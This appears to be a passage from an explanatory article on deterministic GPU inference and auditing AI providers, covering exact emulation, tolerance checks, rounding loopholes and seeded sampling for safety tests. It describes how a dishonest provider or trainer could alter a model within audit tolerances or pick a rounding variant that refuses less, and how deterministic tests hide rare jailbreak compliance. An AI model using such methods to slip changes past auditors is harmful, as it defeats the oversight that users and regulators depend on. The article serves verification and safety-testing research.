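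Exact emulation is slow. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices took 41 to 53 seconds on a laptop-class processor. At that speed, the matrix multiplications in an 8-billion-weight model would take about six seconds per token, or over an hour and a half for a 1,000-token reply. An auditor could still check a small sample, but Hawkeye covers only matrix multiplication on three generations of NVIDIA GPU, and Badash and colleagues have not yet built it into a complete model. The auditor would also need to know the order in which the original kernels added their blocks, which on an ordinary server depends on the batch.

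Allowing a tolerance adds less overhead than requiring an exact match, but the tolerance must be loose enough to accept every run by an honest provider. GPUs often produce different replies even when the provider is honest, so the auditor has to compare numbers such as probabilities or weights instead of text. Badash and colleagues object that nobody has shown such checks to be reliable against a provider that deliberately keeps its changes within the tolerance. Srivastava and colleagues cite successful forgeries against an earlier scheme that compared training weights approximately.

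Small numerical changes can also matter for safety. When Kaya added half of a 4-bit rounding error to a Llama model, its compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 points, but the original model's harmless replies became only 0.005 nats per token less likely on average. The altered model would have passed a test with a tolerance of 0.01 nats per token. Another change of the same size might raise compliance.

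Rounding records leave a smaller loophole. If n values are close enough to a rounding boundary for the auditor to copy the trainer's choice, a dishonest trainer could in principle choose among 2^n versions of the model. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would not allow an arbitrary backdoor, because every version still comes from the agreed data and settings. But Chang and colleagues found that GPU nondeterminism alone can change which prompts a model refuses. A trainer might therefore find a version that refuses less, though it would have to run extra training to produce each candidate.

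### The case against deterministic inference

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that identical output should not be the default goal. It reports that tests with a single deterministic reply underestimated the risk of jailbreaks and other rare harmful behaviour, which appeared only when the researchers sampled many replies and varied the prompts.

Suppose a model complies with a harmful request in 2% of sampled replies. Greedy decoding may produce a refusal every time, but a tester who samples 100 replies has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of seeing the model comply at least once.

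Reproducible software can also sample, so testers don't have to rely on greedy decoding. For each possible token, SGLang computes a noise value from a recorded seed, adds it to the logit and picks the token with the highest total. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, which makes the chance of picking each token exactly equal to its probability. A tester can draw 100 replies with 100 different seeds, measure how often the model complies, and later reproduce any harmful reply from its seed on the same setup. vLLM's deterministic mode also supports seeded sampling.

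Accidental rounding differences are a poor substitute for this kind of sampling. Under greedy decoding, they change the chosen token only when the top candidates are nearly tied, so they would almost never produce a reply whose first token has a 2% probability.

Joshi and colleagues propose a different goal, distributional reproducibility, in which individual replies may vary but the rate of each kind of reply stays the same across seeds, hardware and batches. This is more relevant to a safety test than bit-identical output on one server. Repeating the test on one server cannot establish distributional reproducibility, because the rates may differ on another setup.

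Determinism can hide fragile refusals, which small numerical changes can flip. On an ordinary server, changes in batch size expose some of them by accident. A tester using deterministic kernels has to look for them, either by recording the gap between the top two tokens' scores or by running the same prompts on the public service's setup.
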